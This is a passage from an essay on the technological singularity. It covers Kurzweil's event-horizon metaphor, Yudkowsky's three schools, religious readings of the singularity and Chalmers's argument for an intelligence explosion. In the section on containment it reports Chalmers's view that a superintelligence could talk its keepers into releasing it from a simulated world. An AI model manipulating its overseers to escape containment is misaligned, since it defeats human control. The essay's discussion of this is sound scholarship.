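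Kurzweil set out his full defence of the metaphor in the *Epilogue* (2005) to *The Singularity Is Near*. He first addresses the objection that a mathematical singularity involves values beyond any limit, whereas he expects computing power to remain finite. He estimates that the whole universe could support about 10⁹⁰ calculations per second, or perhaps 10¹²⁰ on more speculative theories. But he argues that singularities in physics are not truly infinite either, because quantum mechanics rules out infinite values. In his view, physicists are interested in the event horizon around the supposed point.

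Outsiders cannot easily see past that horizon, but Kurzweil thinks they are not completely cut off, because black holes give off a faint glow, called Hawking radiation, which may carry coded information about the inside. People have also learned a good deal about black holes by reasoning, without visiting one. He concludes that people can reason about life after the singularity in the same way, and that his use of "singularity" is "no less appropriate" than the physicists'.

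Kurzweil was blunter the next year, in his reply to Kelly's argument about charts. He wrote that the metaphor refers "not to a point of infinity, but rather to the event horizon", and that seeing past it is "difficult rather than impossible".

Physicists call the centre of a black hole a singularity because general relativity fails there, whatever actually happens in nature. The comparison with physicists leaves this out. Kurzweil's exponential gives a finite value for every date, and he does not think his theory fails in 2045. In the *Epilogue* he applies it to 2099, when he expects civilisation to perform 10⁶⁰ calculations per second. He asks how brains limited to between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ could imagine what such a civilisation will think and do. That is a good question about the limits of the reader's imagination, but it does not show that the formula fails.

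Kurzweil also writes that if a future civilisation learned to create and colonise other universes, its intelligence could eventually exceed any finite level. He says that this is exactly what one can say of a mathematical singularity. But anything that grows forever without a ceiling, even at a constant rate, eventually exceeds any finite level. At a finite-time singularity, a quantity has to pass every level before a fixed date.

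### Checking the physics

Kurzweil got some of the physics wrong. He told Kelly that densities at the horizon are large enough to make it difficult to see past. But there need not be any matter at the horizon, and a big black hole has a low average density. Dividing the mass of the black hole in the galaxy M87, about 6.5 billion Suns, by the volume of a sphere the size of its horizon gives a density lower than that of air. Light cannot escape because of the shape of spacetime, not because matter blocks it.

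His statement that quantum mechanics rules out infinite values turns a hope into a result, because physicists have no tested quantum theory of gravity.

Kurzweil also makes a mistake about Hawking radiation. He relies on a popular picture in which pairs of particles form near the horizon, and one of each pair falls in while the other escapes. The two are entangled, so measurements on them are correlated in ways that no separate description of each particle can explain. He suggests that the escaping particles therefore reflect what is happening inside. But measuring one entangled particle reveals nothing about what has been done to the other, so entanglement alone cannot carry information out of a black hole.

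It is actually the source of the puzzle. If each escaping particle is entangled only with a partner inside, the radiation is random, and once the hole has evaporated, the record of what fell in is lost. For the information to survive, later radiation must be entangled with earlier radiation. Hawking long thought the information was lost, but he conceded a bet on the question in 2004, as Kurzweil correctly reports. In 2019 Geoffrey Penington, and separately Ahmed Almheiri and colleagues, published calculations in which the radiation behaves as it should if the information gets out. Most theorists now believe it does, though they disagree on how. Astronomers have never detected Hawking radiation from a black hole.

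Even on this view, an outsider would learn very little. In 1993 the physicist Don Page calculated that the radiation carries almost no usable information until the hole has lost about half its surface area. For a hole with the mass of the Sun, that takes more than 10⁶⁷ years. Kurzweil's analogy also has no counterpart to the radiation, since nothing from 2045 reaches the present.

Kurzweil's better argument is the one about reasoning, which does not depend on the radiation. Physicists can describe what happens just inside a horizon because the laws there are the same as outside. In this respect the analogy fits Kurzweil's view that the law of accelerating returns will still hold past the singularity, but it fits poorly with Vinge's view that people's models would fail there.

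### Travellers and outsiders

An event horizon hides events from observers who stay outside it, but most people who live through a technological change are carried along and see what happens next. No signal from the future reaches the present, with or without a singularity, so the fact that a forecaster in 2005 could not observe 2045 is not enough to make the singularity a horizon.

The analogy works better between two groups of people alive at the same time, as in Brand's divided society. In the first chapter of Kurzweil's 2005 book, reprinted by The Kurzweil Library, the rupture in history likewise exists only from the point of view of people without enhancements. But a traveller inside a black hole cannot send a message out, while a superhuman mind could still send messages to unenhanced people, who would have difficulty understanding them. People often manage with a partial understanding.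 For example, a patient who cannot follow the immunology behind a vaccine can still find out that it works.

A black hole's horizon also has a definite location, even though no local measurement can find it. The limit of foresight instead moves as people advance, like the horizon at sea, which a ship never crosses. Lorrey argued that people who amplified their intelligence on the way to the singularity would also become better at imagining what came next. He concluded, "The singularity is ALWAYS in the future. It will NEVER be reached."

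A short blog post, *The event horizon is near*, suggests that the two kinds of horizon are less different than they seem, because to someone falling into a black hole the horizon always appears to be further down. The blackness does appear to stay ahead of her, but she crosses the actual horizon at a definite moment by her own watch. If the analogy holds, a society that always sees the singularity ahead might already have passed an important boundary.

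How far ahead people can predict also depends on the question. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, while meteorologists can forecast rain for a week or two. An event horizon blocks every kind of signal, so it is a poor model for this variation. In the 1998 debate, Finney (1998) pointed out that ants can predict some of what people do, though human mental life is far beyond them. He thought people might likewise draw simple conclusions about minds much greater than their own.

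An event horizon does resemble an irreversible change in that a traveller crosses it without noticing and can never come back. A horizon can also form around a traveller floating in empty space at the middle of a huge hollow shell of matter that is collapsing evenly towards her. She feels no gravity from the shell, and her instruments show nothing unusual. But at some moment before the shell arrives, it becomes too late for any light she sends outwards to escape, so she is already inside an event horizon. If somebody had blown the shell apart in time, there would never have been a horizon around her.

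An event horizon is a useful picture of a point of no return, because whether someone has crossed it depends on what happens later. Whether people could still turn back from a technology may likewise depend on what governments and companies go on to do, and nothing measurable today will settle it. The analogy fits a soft takeoff much better than a hard one, because people might pass through a soft takeoff without agreeing that it had begun, while a hard takeoff would be obvious.

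Whether a technological change will be irreversible depends on facts about the technology, so the event-horizon analogy cannot establish it. Kurzweil's appeal to Hawking radiation slightly weakens the analogy, because if information escapes a black hole, the boundary may not be an event horizon in the strict sense. Hawking argued in 2014 that black holes have no event horizons, only boundaries that trap light temporarily.

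A change can be irreversible without anyone losing control. People cannot go back to hunting and gathering, because it would feed only a small fraction of the eight billion now alive, but farmers still decide what to plant. The event-horizon analogy illustrates irreversibility well, and it supports unpredictability only for outsiders who rely on observation alone. It does not support a forecast of loss of control, because a horizon gives no information about who decides things on the far side. The image suited both Brand, who found the prospect frightening and assumed that people would "somehow dodge it or finesse it", and Kurzweil, who looked forward to gaining power over his fate.

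### Yudkowsky's three schools

By 2007 writers were using "singularity" for several different ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated them into three schools of thought in a post for the institute's blog (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he names |
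|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the recent past suggests | Change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence and make the future different in kind | Predicting a superhuman mind requires being at least as clever, so the future after it is "absolutely unpredictable" | Vinge |
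| Intelligence explosion | Cleverer minds can make still cleverer minds, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Good and Yudkowsky |

The chain reaction in the last row requires each improvement in intelligence to lead, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, a single improvement would set off a series that died out after a total of ten, while at 1.1 the fiftieth round alone would bring more than a hundred. Yudkowsky thought that the rounds would also become much shorter once the work ran at the speed of transistors instead of neurons. He did not expect the rise to follow a smooth exponential.

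Yudkowsky argues that the three core claims support one another, because accelerating technology makes superhuman minds likely sooner, and those minds could then improve themselves. But the strong claims, he says, tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who describes 2099 by extending Moore's law past the arrival of superhuman AI. The strong event-horizon claim implies that nobody can make such a forecast, because it would require outguessing a superhuman mind. Progress would also be faster than forecast if the strong explosion claim is right, because the old curve reflects the speed of human engineers.

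Kurzweil's *Epilogue* makes exactly this forecast, giving a figure of 10⁶⁰ for a civilisation that he says people can hardly imagine. His main dates have the same problem. He expects machines to match people in 2029 and then quickly overtake them, yet he reaches 2045 by extending the same price curve for another sixteen years. He could reply that engineers have used computers to design chips for decades, so the curve already includes some of the feedback. That would answer the explosion school only if the feedback did not become much stronger once machines could do the engineers' work alone.

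The event-horizon and explosion schools also conflict, though Yudkowsky does not spell out how. If everything after the first superhuman mind is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict that it will improve itself until it reaches physical limits. A forecaster who accepts this unpredictability can still date the mind's arrival, as an astronomer can say when a traveller will reach an event horizon without describing the inside, but cannot consistently describe what happens afterwards.

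The strong event-horizon claim is also the least convincing of the three on its own. Yudkowsky illustrates the weakness with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. A person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to predict its moves, but a weaker player could still predict that it would win.

Yudkowsky names Vinge as this school's advocate and calls its thesis the original meaning of "singularity". He thinks Vinge coined the word, but Ulam had applied it to technology in 1958. The core claim fits Vinge well, since he treated superhuman intelligence as the essence of the idea and compared the change to the rise of humankind. The strong claim fits what he told Kelly in about 1995. When critics objected to it in 1998, Vinge replied that his intuition still favoured it, but that he increasingly found a more moderate view plausible. In the same debate he stressed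 that the form of the post-singularity world was "not at all specified or restricted", and said that he liked speculating about it. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he treated unpredictability as a matter of degree, calling what lies beyond the singularity "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before".

The school's name fits him worse. In the same talk Vinge explained that he had chosen "singularity" to mean a place where some regularity is lost and the rules change profoundly. That describes the centre of a black hole, not its edge. In 1998 he had also declined to replace the word with "horizon". He belonged partly to the other two schools, since he took his dates from the trend in computer hardware and the idea of a runaway from Good. He also forecast that the runaway would be beyond control, which is inconsistent with a strict view that the future was absolutely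 unpredictable.

Kurzweil had claimed the event horizon as his own metaphor a year before Yudkowsky placed him in a different school. Kurzweil used it to mean that what lay beyond the singularity was hard to see but open to reasoning, whereas Yudkowsky's second school used it to mean that such reasoning was useless.

Yudkowsky wanted a school to have premises that lead to a conclusion, and he rejected other definitions because they had none. One, from an extropian FAQ, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow down. He asked what made that moment interesting apart from the definition. He was more annoyed by a fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", in which the singularity is some huge, unspecified event that only nerds believe in, or "geek religion". He attributed this meaning to people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article.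 Brand had already reported in 1999 that some enthusiasts agreed on about 2035 as the date of what they themselves called the "techno-rapture".

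## The singularity read as religion and ideology, 2000 to 2026

People had been comparing the singularity to the Christian end of the world for about a decade when Yudkowsky complained about the label "geek religion" in 2007. Some of the singularity's enthusiasts had started the comparison as a joke. Scholars of religion later developed it in detail. Other critics treat the singularity as an ideology and ask whose interests the belief serves.

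### "The Rapture for nerds"

Many American evangelicals believe in the Rapture, in which God will lift believers into heaven in immortal bodies and leave everyone else behind to face disaster. Hughes (2012), in *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, traces the doctrine to the preacher John Darby in the 1830s. The extropians' word "techno-rapture" alludes to the Rapture, and the technology magazine Red Herring (1999) reported that they used it as a joke.

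The better-known phrase, "the Rapture for nerds", is usually credited to the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod. According to SF Encyclopedia, a character in his novel *The Cassini Division* (1998) calls the singularity by that name. Shalizi (1999) used the phrase in the title of a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. In 2012 Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross published a comic novel called *The Rapture of the Nerds*.

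People who quote the phrase as a put-down rarely mention the plot of MacLeod's novel. The phrase mocks the nerds' hopes, but in the novel their forecast came true. They copied their minds into machines and became superhuman, and the heroine wants to destroy their descendants because she thinks they threaten humanity.

Doctorow (2007) argued in *The Progressive Apocalypse and Other Futurismic Delights* that people who think each generation is worse than the last expect the decline to end in an apocalypse. In his account, people who believe in progress also need an end point, if only because they run out of improvements to imagine, and for them it is the singularity. But Doctorow described Vinge's singularity as the uploading of minds into software, which is not among the four routes in Vinge's 1993 paper.

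The writer Damien Broderick, who had published a book on the singularity in 1997, replied in the comments under Doctorow's column. He pointed out that Vinge had noticed the comparison with religion by 1986, when Vinge called it "an ironic accident of the calendar" that religious excitement about transcendental events coincided with objective evidence of a coming singularity. Broderick insisted that the singularity was only a metaphor drawn from an exponential graph, though such a graph has no singularity. Five years later, Broderick (2012) himself raised the possibility of a change that was "neither Apocalypse nor Parousia [the return of Christ] but some secular mix of both".

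### Parallels with scripture

The British philosopher John Gray put Kurzweil in a longer history of people who looked to science for an escape from death in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011). Most of the book is about two earlier groups: English scholars who tried to contact the dead through mediums, and Bolsheviks, among them Leonid Krasin, who hoped that science would one day resurrect the dead and helped to preserve Lenin's body. To Gray, the singularity echoes apocalyptic myths in which a single event interrupts history and transforms the world. His examples show that clever people have often mistaken a wish for a scientific result, but not that Kurzweil did, since the price of computing is much easier to check than a message from a medium.

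In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, closely compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses such as Revelation and 4 Ezra. The ancient writers felt trapped in a world where evil was winning, and they expected God to replace it with a new one, where the righteous would live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil, in Geraci's reading, feel trapped in bodies that limit the mind and eventually kill it. They expect evolution to produce a new world of machine intelligence, where people will live on in machines or virtual bodies.

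Krüger traces the idea back to Enlightenment writers who believed that progress was accelerating. The historian Edward Gibbon described it as "infinitely slow in the beginning". This belief gave people reason to support the cause of progress, because they might live to see the benefits and would share in them if they joined. Following the scholar Ernst Benz, Krüger traces the expectation further back, to Christians who thought that history was speeding up towards its end. Columbus, for example, was convinced the end was near and saw the lands he reached as Satan's last empire, where missionaries had yet to go.

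Krüger also connects the singularity with the American frontier. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, used the frontier as a metaphor for research in his report *Science – The Endless Frontier*. Kurzweil's singularity would end that search in 2045, exactly a hundred years later, and Krüger concludes that Kurzweil presents himself as the last prophet. The hundred-year interval looks like a coincidence, because Kurzweil derived the date from the falling price of computing.

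The table lists some of the closest parallels and the texts that scholars offer for them.

| Parallel | Religious source | Writing on the singularity | Who draws it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New bodies | Paul promises that the dead will rise imperishable (1 Corinthians 15) | Moravec describes scanning a brain and running the mind on a computer | Geraci |
| Signs of the end | Revelation lists disasters and battles before the Last Judgement | Kurzweil lists milestones that will precede 2045 | Krüger |
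| A light too bright to look at | Anselm of Canterbury cannot look directly into the light where God dwells | Kurzweil compares the singularity to the sun, best seen by squinting | Diane Proudfoot, cited by Krüger |
| People left behind | Unbelievers suffer the Tribulation | Moravec warns that an entity that falls behind its neighbours "is likely to be eaten" | Hughes |

The scholars disagree about what the singularity resembles. Krüger notes that Christian salvation depends on God's judgement of a person's conduct, whereas the writers he studied offer immortality to everybody. Hughes finds that most believers in the singularity expect the well connected to merge with the machines and others to miss out. Christians have taught both that everyone will be saved and that only a chosen few will be, and some have described heaven in detail while others have refused to picture it. Almost any forecast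 of a great change will therefore resemble some version of Christian teaching.

Quotations from fiction are even weaker evidence. The article *There and Back Again* presents Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005) as encouraging readers to believe in the singularity, but Krüger ends his paper by quoting a character from it who dismisses the singularity as a "load of religious junk".

### Do believers choose the date they need?

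If people forecast the singularity because they want to escape death, they should predict dates within their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a professor at MIT, reported in 1993 that most of her colleagues expected science to conquer death by about the time they turned seventy. Krüger relies on her account and also cites a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. They collected 257 predictions about AI and found that many forecasters expected human-level AI in fifteen to twenty-five years, no matter when they were writing.

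Armstrong and Sotala also looked for the pattern Maes had described, using forecasters whose ages they knew, and found no sign of it. Krüger does not mention this. Their study covered forecasts about AI, while Maes looked at forecasts about immortality, so both could be right. But Armstrong and Sotala's result suggests that many of the dates were guesses, set far enough ahead to be safe and near enough to be interesting, rather than wishes for personal rescue.

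Krüger proposes, half seriously, a "Law of Increasing Disappointment", under which the predictions grow while the results do not. The law has become less convincing since 2021, because many researchers have moved their forecasts for human-level AI closer to Kurzweil's.

### Singularitarians

Singularitarianism was a movement as well as an idea. The extropian Mark Potts introduced the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the singularity, but it came to mean someone who works to bring it about. In 2000 Yudkowsky wrote *The Singularitarian Principles*, which insisted that the singularity was a natural event, not a mystical one. Yet Krüger quotes him from the same period as working "to save everyone, heal the planet, solve all the problems of the world". Yudkowsky also co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superhuman AI. Within a year he was worried that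 such an AI would not automatically be benevolent, and he began working on how to make it so.

Hughes is a sociologist on the left wing of transhumanism, the movement to improve human bodies and minds through technology, and he helped to run the World Transhumanist Association. He describes singularitarians as a millennialist sect, a group that expects a perfect age to begin soon. He is not a neutral witness, since in 2009 libertarians and singularitarians pushed his allies off the association's board. His surveys show that the wider movement was not devout. In 2007 more than nine in ten members expected progress to come from human effort rather than divine intervention, and only a minority expected the singularity by 2050.

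Some believers welcomed the comparison with religion. In a 2006 document, the Mormon Transhumanist Association matched the singularity with the Millennium, Christ's thousand-year reign. Kurzweil included a joke picture of himself as a street prophet in *The Singularity Is Near*. Others were offended. In Singularity Weblog's *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, a contributor compared the singularity to heart transplants, which save lives without anyone calling them miracles. However, sceptics can check the results of heart transplants, whereas no singularity had yet happened.

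### Lanier on who decides

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped develop virtual reality, objected for political reasons. His essay "One Half a Manifesto" (2000) attacked what he called "cybernetic totalism", the belief that people are nothing more than patterns of information and that computers will soon overtake them. He doubted the forecast because software remained fragile even as hardware became faster. But he worried more about how the belief affects the people who hold it, whether or not it is true.

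Lanier develops this argument over several later works. People decide what a program is for, which data it uses and what counts as a good result. If others believe that the program judges for itself, they stop asking who made those decisions. They may also change their behaviour to suit it. A borrower who takes on unnecessary loans to improve a credit score makes the scoring formula look better than it is. In *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), Lanier applied this to the Turing test, which a machine can pass either by becoming more intelligent or because the judge has lowered her standards. In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), he applied it to translation programs, which learn from the work of human translators. If everyone credits the machine, nobody thinks of paying the translators.

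Unlike Good and Vinge, Lanier describes a loss of control in which people stop using power they still have and could take back. Hughes similarly writes that most singularitarians treat technological progress as independent of human decisions, just as religious millennialists treat prophetic history. If nothing can stop the singularity, governments have little to do, which may explain why the idea appeals to libertarians.

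This criticism fits Kurzweil better than Vinge. Kurzweil stresses that his curves continued through wars and depressions, as if nobody's decisions made much difference. Vinge thought people's decisions would make the singularity inevitable, because each competitor would fear falling behind.

Karl Popper distinguished prophecies, which predict events that people can do nothing to prevent, such as a typhoon, from technological predictions, which describe what people must do to get a certain result, such as how to build a shelter that will withstand a typhoon. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places speculation about the singularity on the border between the two. A forecast that people will lose control whatever they do is a prophecy and can discourage them from trying to prevent that loss, while a forecast that they will lose control unless they solve a particular problem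 encourages them to work on it.

Lanier's argument does not rule out loss of control. People can be responsible for building an AI system and still be unable to stop it later, just as engineers who choose every detail of a dam cannot stop the water once the dam bursts.

### A family of ideologies

In "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres placed singularitarianism in a family of seven ideologies. The acronym stands for:

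- transhumanism
- extropianism
- singularitarianism
- cosmism, which looks forward to spreading intelligence through the universe
- rationalism, here an online community that formed around Yudkowsky's writing
- effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited money and time
- longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the distant future

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and funders and descend from twentieth-century eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. They believe the movements' shared vision drives much of the race to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can. In their view, the race concentrates power and harms people who are already badly off, while the companies claim to be benefiting humanity.

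Some people did belong to several of these movements. Yudkowsky, for instance, was active in the extropian movement and then helped to found both singularitarianism and rationalism. The line of descent is weaker evidence about the forecast, because Good's argument for an intelligence explosion does not depend on any claim about heredity. Hughes and Eli Sennesh, answering earlier versions of the argument in 2023, compared the bundle to a conspiracy theory that ignored futurists on the left. In Hughes's surveys from 2003 to 2007, left-wing transhumanists outnumbered conservatives and libertarians by two to one. He also reports that nearly all transhumanists reject state control of reproduction. These findings count against the idea of a single political programme, though rich backers can give a minority more influence than the majority.

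Apart from their historical argument, Gebru and Torres argue that a machine meant to do everything cannot be tested properly. Engineers test a bridge or a drug for a defined use, but nobody can define the normal conditions of use for such a machine. They recommend building systems for specific tasks instead. Although they reject the singularity as an ideology, they conclude, like many who fear superintelligence, that companies should not be trying to build such a machine.

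In *More Everything Forever* (2025), Adam Becker, a science journalist trained in astrophysics, argues that the promise of salvation through technology reduces social problems to technical ones, justifies endless growth for the tech industry, and lets the industry's leaders disregard ordinary limits, including moral ones. For example, if superintelligence will cure every disease, its builders can present almost anything they do to speed its arrival as a public service.

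A forecast from someone who stands to gain from it deserves extra checking, but it can still be correct. AI developers also don't benefit from every part of this forecast. Warning that their product could kill everyone makes it sound powerful, as Becker's allies often point out, but it also makes regulation more likely. Becker's argument is better at explaining why investors like the optimistic version than why anyone believes the pessimistic one.

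### Correcting for the bias

Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, largely accepts the reading of the singularity as religion but does not dismiss the forecasts. He finds the same millennial impulse in revolutionary socialism and fascism, which appealed to science or the nation instead of prophecy. He argues that knowing the typical errors of millennial movements helps people separate a sound estimate of risk from the hopes and fears that come with it.

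*James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) lists four such errors: too much optimism, too much pessimism, fatalistic passivity, and the belief that one's own group will save the world. Hughes thought that Yudkowsky's institute, which planned to build a friendly machine that would protect everyone, had made the last error. Each error suggests a check. For example, optimists can ask what would make their forecast fail, and a group that believes it will save the world can ask outsiders to examine its plan.

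The Kenyon Review's *About the “Singularity”* (2013) argues that asking whether Kurzweil's forecast is accurate misunderstands prophecy, which reveals the hopes and anxieties of its age. The historian Michael Bess argues in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* that Kurzweil's story of a universe moving towards a goal can be neither confirmed nor refuted, because nobody can stand outside history and see the whole. Bess is right about the cosmic goal, but Kurzweil also made a hardware forecast for 2020 that could be checked, and it proved too high.

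Many people who expect superintelligence fear it and do not hope for paradise. Good came to expect extinction, and Yudkowsky now argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. A wish for immortality does not easily explain these views. The views still resemble apocalyptic religion, which has always included destruction, and Hughes counts excessive pessimism among the millennial errors. But the resemblance alone does not establish whether the danger is real. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* finds the philosopher Toby Ord's warnings about AI closer to those of some evangelicals than to those of climate scientists, but concludes that AI poses a real risk to humanity.

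The religious reading helps to explain why Kurzweil's version of the singularity joins accelerating computers to victory over death and a destiny for the universe. Nothing in the mathematics or physics connects these ideas, but the Christian story of the end of the world had joined similar ones long before. The reading also helps to explain why the word "singularity" attracts some people and embarrasses others, including the safety researchers who later stopped using it. Good's 1965 argument needs neither immortality nor a cosmic destiny, so someone who rejects both still has to decide whether machines could improve their own designs and whether people could keep them under control.

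## The philosophers' arguments, 2010 to 2026

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow the first ultraintelligent machine, and for forty-five years few academic philosophers examined that claim. David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, suspected that they had avoided the idea because it seemed speculative. In 2010 he divided Good's few lines into separate premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

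Chalmers noted that people used "singularity" in several senses. In the loosest, it means technological change so rapid that its consequences are unpredictable. In the strictest, it means a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. Chalmers used the word in an intermediate sense, which he considered the core one, to mean an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. A singularity in this sense need not involve infinite quantities or an unforeseeable future, and the definition does not specify who would be in control afterwards.

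The strict sense of "singularity" requires what Chalmers calls a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. If designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are programs running on those computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last. This hyperbolic pattern fits infinitely many doublings into four years. Machines' speed and intelligence could each increase without the other. Chalmers expects physics to stop the growth of both short of infinity, though perhaps far above the human level.

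### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is his name for superintelligence, a machine at least as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs as follows:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
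3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within further decades.
4. So there will be AI++ within centuries.

Chalmers qualifies each line of his argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban or a loss of interest. He does not count everything that might prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion trivially true.

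Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and that engineers will eventually simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should manage it faster. In 2012 he gave the evolutionary argument a smaller role, after Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out a bias in the evidence. Intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it almost never does elsewhere.

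The second premise depends on how engineers build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get a more intelligent system. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but as he notes, doing it better does not make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain into a computer is not obviously extendible either, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still average. Machine learning looks extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. AI developers have since used machine learning and repeatedly built more capable systems by extending it.

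In 2010, Chalmers said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it somewhat more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

### Why proportionality carries the weight

The third premise comes from Good and depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence, and the best machine they can design scores 110. If the thesis holds, this machine can design one 10 per cent better than people could, so the next machine scores 121 and the one after it 133. Chalmers also considers a case in which the gains shrink, from 10 per cent to 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

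| Generation | Score if every gain is 10% | Score if each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 49 | about 10,700 | 121.4 |

If every generation gains 10 per cent, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people. If each gain is a tenth larger than the one before (10 per cent, 11, 12.1 and so on), twenty generations are enough. If each gain is half the one before, the machines improve for ever but never become 22 per cent more intelligent than people. With either equal or halving gains, people build AI+ and every machine designs a better one. Whether the result is superintelligence or a machine about a fifth more intelligent than its makers depends only on the proportionality thesis.

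Chalmers offers little evidence for the thesis. He suggests that Alan Turing's ability as a designer was only slightly greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing of importance. In the example, the thesis has to hold only for forty-nine generations of one type of machine, not for every possible system or indefinitely.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured, a problem that Walsh later raised, so Chalmers limits it to measures that match the ordinary idea of intelligence. He also shows that the argument can be made without the concept of intelligence. It works for any ability that can be used to increase itself, as programming might if better programmers write better programming machines. Increasing that ability must also increase others that people care about, such as doing science or waging war, and whether it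 does is a separate question for each one. An explosion in programming skill might make science much faster without increasing wisdom.

After hearing Chalmers present the argument in a talk, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of IEET, a transhumanist institute, that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The version of the argument about self-feeding abilities answers this complaint best, because programming skill is easier to test than intelligence.

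### Defeaters and containment

Chalmers considers diminishing returns a serious obstacle but thinks motives are more likely to prevent a singularity. People may decide not to build AI+. The machines may also decline to build successors, either because their designers made them reluctant or because they see that a successor would not serve their interests. When Chalmers discussed a ban with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not impose one, since a foreign power might then build AI+ first. Vinge had used the same reasoning to call the singularity inevitable, but Chalmers concludes only that a ban might not last indefinitely.

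Chalmers thinks the outcome could depend largely on what the machines value, but he does not forecast that people will lose control. If a very powerful machine valued scientific progress and was indifferent to people, he would not expect people to survive in the long run. He recommends that designers first run such systems inside a simulated world and study them there. A perfectly sealed simulation would be pointless because people must observe a machine to learn from it, and what they observe can influence them. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could work out what to tell its keepers to get them to release it, so Chalmers concludes that "if it wants to escape, it almost certainly will".

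He is more hopeful about the early stages, when the machines are weaker and designers can withhold information about people from them. The developers of today's language models gave up that safeguard by training them on human writing.

### The commentaries of 2012

In 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper. By his rough count, fifteen endorsed the singularity or treated it sympathetically, three were mildly sceptical and seven rejected it.

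The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to the third premise on the grounds that a series of shrinking gains approaches a limit. Chalmers answered that his argument defines each generation as better than its designer by at least a fixed amount. This answers the formal objection, but a definition cannot guarantee that anyone will be able to build the next generation. Chalmers agreed that the proportionality thesis was the real issue, but argued that even if nobody could design a cleverer machine, faster and more numerous machines might have nearly the same effect. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. But much of that time went into building plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking would not have shortened that work by much.

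Others doubted that machines could get so far. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and logician, argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class. Chalmers replied that mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class, so a machine could be much more intelligent than people and still belong to it. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, and other commentators stressed bodies and culture. Chalmers thought designers could give a machine all of these.

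Hanson questioned the importance of the conclusion because he thought superintelligence would come eventually even without AI. He noted that scores on intelligence tests were already rising by about three points per decade and that human culture was developing too. Chalmers answered that at this rate, scores would rise by only 90 points in three centuries, far less than the gap between a mouse and a person. The philosopher Jesse Prinz warned that human life might end long before anybody built a superintelligent machine. Chalmers could accept this, because a catastrophe is one of his defeaters.

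He was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on proportionality. A teacher in one of his audiences at Berkeley had challenged it better, with a parody of Good's argument. The parody defines a superteacher as someone better at every kind of teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. One likely reason this does not happen is that a teacher cannot enlarge a pupil's brain, whereas a designer can enlarge a machine. The parody therefore does not refute Good. But it has the same form as his argument, which shows that the form proves nothing without facts about machines.

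### Recalcitrance and reinvestment

Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, mostly avoided the word "singularity", but in *Superintelligence* (2014) he tried to make the growth assumption more precise:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

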